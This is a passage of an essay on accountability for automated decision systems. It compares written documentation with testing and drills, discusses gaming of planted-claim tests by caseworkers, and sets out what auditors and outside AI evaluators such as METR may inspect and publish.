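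Regulators and courts can reward the same habit. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman describes how US employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges came to accept these as signs of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. New York's hiring law allows a similar response, because an employer can meet its duty to publish an audit with one that contains very little information about its own hiring.

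*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that standard metrics can create an appearance of compliance when they become detached from the setting where people use a system, without addressing the harm there. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that more AI regulation may even leave organisations with less control. At the benefits agency, for example, if a new reporting duty took half the time of the staff who recheck 200 claims a week, the sample would fall to 100. The agency would then have more documentation but would notice a faulty update later. The evidence from New York, however, points more towards weak enforcement than towards too much regulation.

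### The case for documents

Agencies that want to test more still need to write things down, because a test needs something to test against. For this reason, a bad document that outsiders can read is often more useful than a good practice they can't see. The auditor could refute the fallback plan in two phone calls because it listed which departments would help, how many people they would send and when. The Comptroller could show that the city's reviewers had skipped their own procedure because the procedure was in writing. Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random scores only because the law had forced employers to publish something.

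Documents also assign responsibility. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends recording who owns a system, who may authorise changes, who reviews its performance and where staff should take a problem. A drill can show that nobody ended the payment holds on time, but unless a document assigned that task, the duty manager and the engineers can each say it was the other's job. A new head of claims also learns from the document what the last one promised.

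A serious objection to testing is that it takes too much staff time. A town council with three benefits officers can't spare one of them for the 90 hours a full audit takes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes scaling documentation to the stakes, and tests should be scaled the same way. The council could test only the five claims whose failure would hurt people most, which would take about 20 hours. It could share tests of the software with other councils that use the same product. It can't share tests of its own staff, but some of those are quick, such as the ten-minute check that the right person's account can stop the model.

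A legislature can also encourage testing without requiring it. Connecticut's new rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, don't require bias audits, but the Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This spares small employers a compulsory audit, but it also lets the employers with the most to hide choose not to test.

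Drills and metrics can also be gamed. Caseworkers may learn to recognise planted claims, managers may schedule drills for quiet mornings, and an auditor may try several datasets and publish the one with the best impact ratio. This is a good reason not to rely on any single test, but a weaker reason to rely on documents, because they are easier to fake. To pass a planted-claims test dishonestly, caseworkers have to spot the planted claims and release them, while faking a document only requires writing something false.

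Auditors can often detect gaming by comparing results on planted claims with a random recheck of real ones. If caseworkers release 48 of 50 planted claims but the recheck shows that they catch only an eighth of the real wrong flags, they have probably learned which claims are planted.

An audit that penalizes agencies for disclosing gaps can make later records less candid. The benefits agency admitted in its record that nothing enforces the ban on judging caseworkers by how many flags they release. If the auditor counts that admission as a defect and overlooks a vaguer record elsewhere, next year's author will write something vaguer. The auditor should be more lenient about a gap that the agency disclosed, with a date for fixing it, than about one that took the auditor three days to find.

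### Who may inspect and who may publish

An auditor needs enough access to follow the procedure, and must be able to publish the result for the public to learn it. Galdón-Clavell cites Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit requires access to a system's inner workings and the organisation around it, as well as its outputs.

Two AI companies gave outsiders this kind of access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two companies' terms with those of the audits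 above.

| Assessor | What they can inspect | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Bias auditors under New York's hiring law | Usually not the vendor's software or training data | The law requires only a summary, which the employer posts |
| New York State Comptroller | The department's staff, policies and complaint data | A full report |
| Galdón-Clavell in Barcelona | Five years of candidate records, but not the vendor's matching method | The findings on bias and fairness, the only subject the funding covered |
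| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee could see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Of the company arrangements, METR's with Anthropic looks the strongest, because inside access helps METR see whether staff follow a written safeguard and Anthropic can't block an unwelcome report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI admitted more organisations, but an agreed scope can limit an audit more than redactions do. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph and ask what it contained, but they may not think to ask about a subject the assessors didn't examine.

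Both companies also let outsiders in voluntarily and chose which ones, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave. The Comptroller didn't need the department's invitation either, although the department could decline some of the recommendations.

The benefits agency has to pay its auditor, so it should settle the terms of the audit before anyone knows the results. The contract could let the auditor choose the samples, interview any caseworker without a manager present, and publish within 30 days. The agency could remove only claimants' personal details and security information, and the report would list each removal with its reason. The supplier has to accept the same terms in its own contract. Otherwise, when a question depends on how the model works, the auditor will have the same difficulty as Galdón-Clavell.
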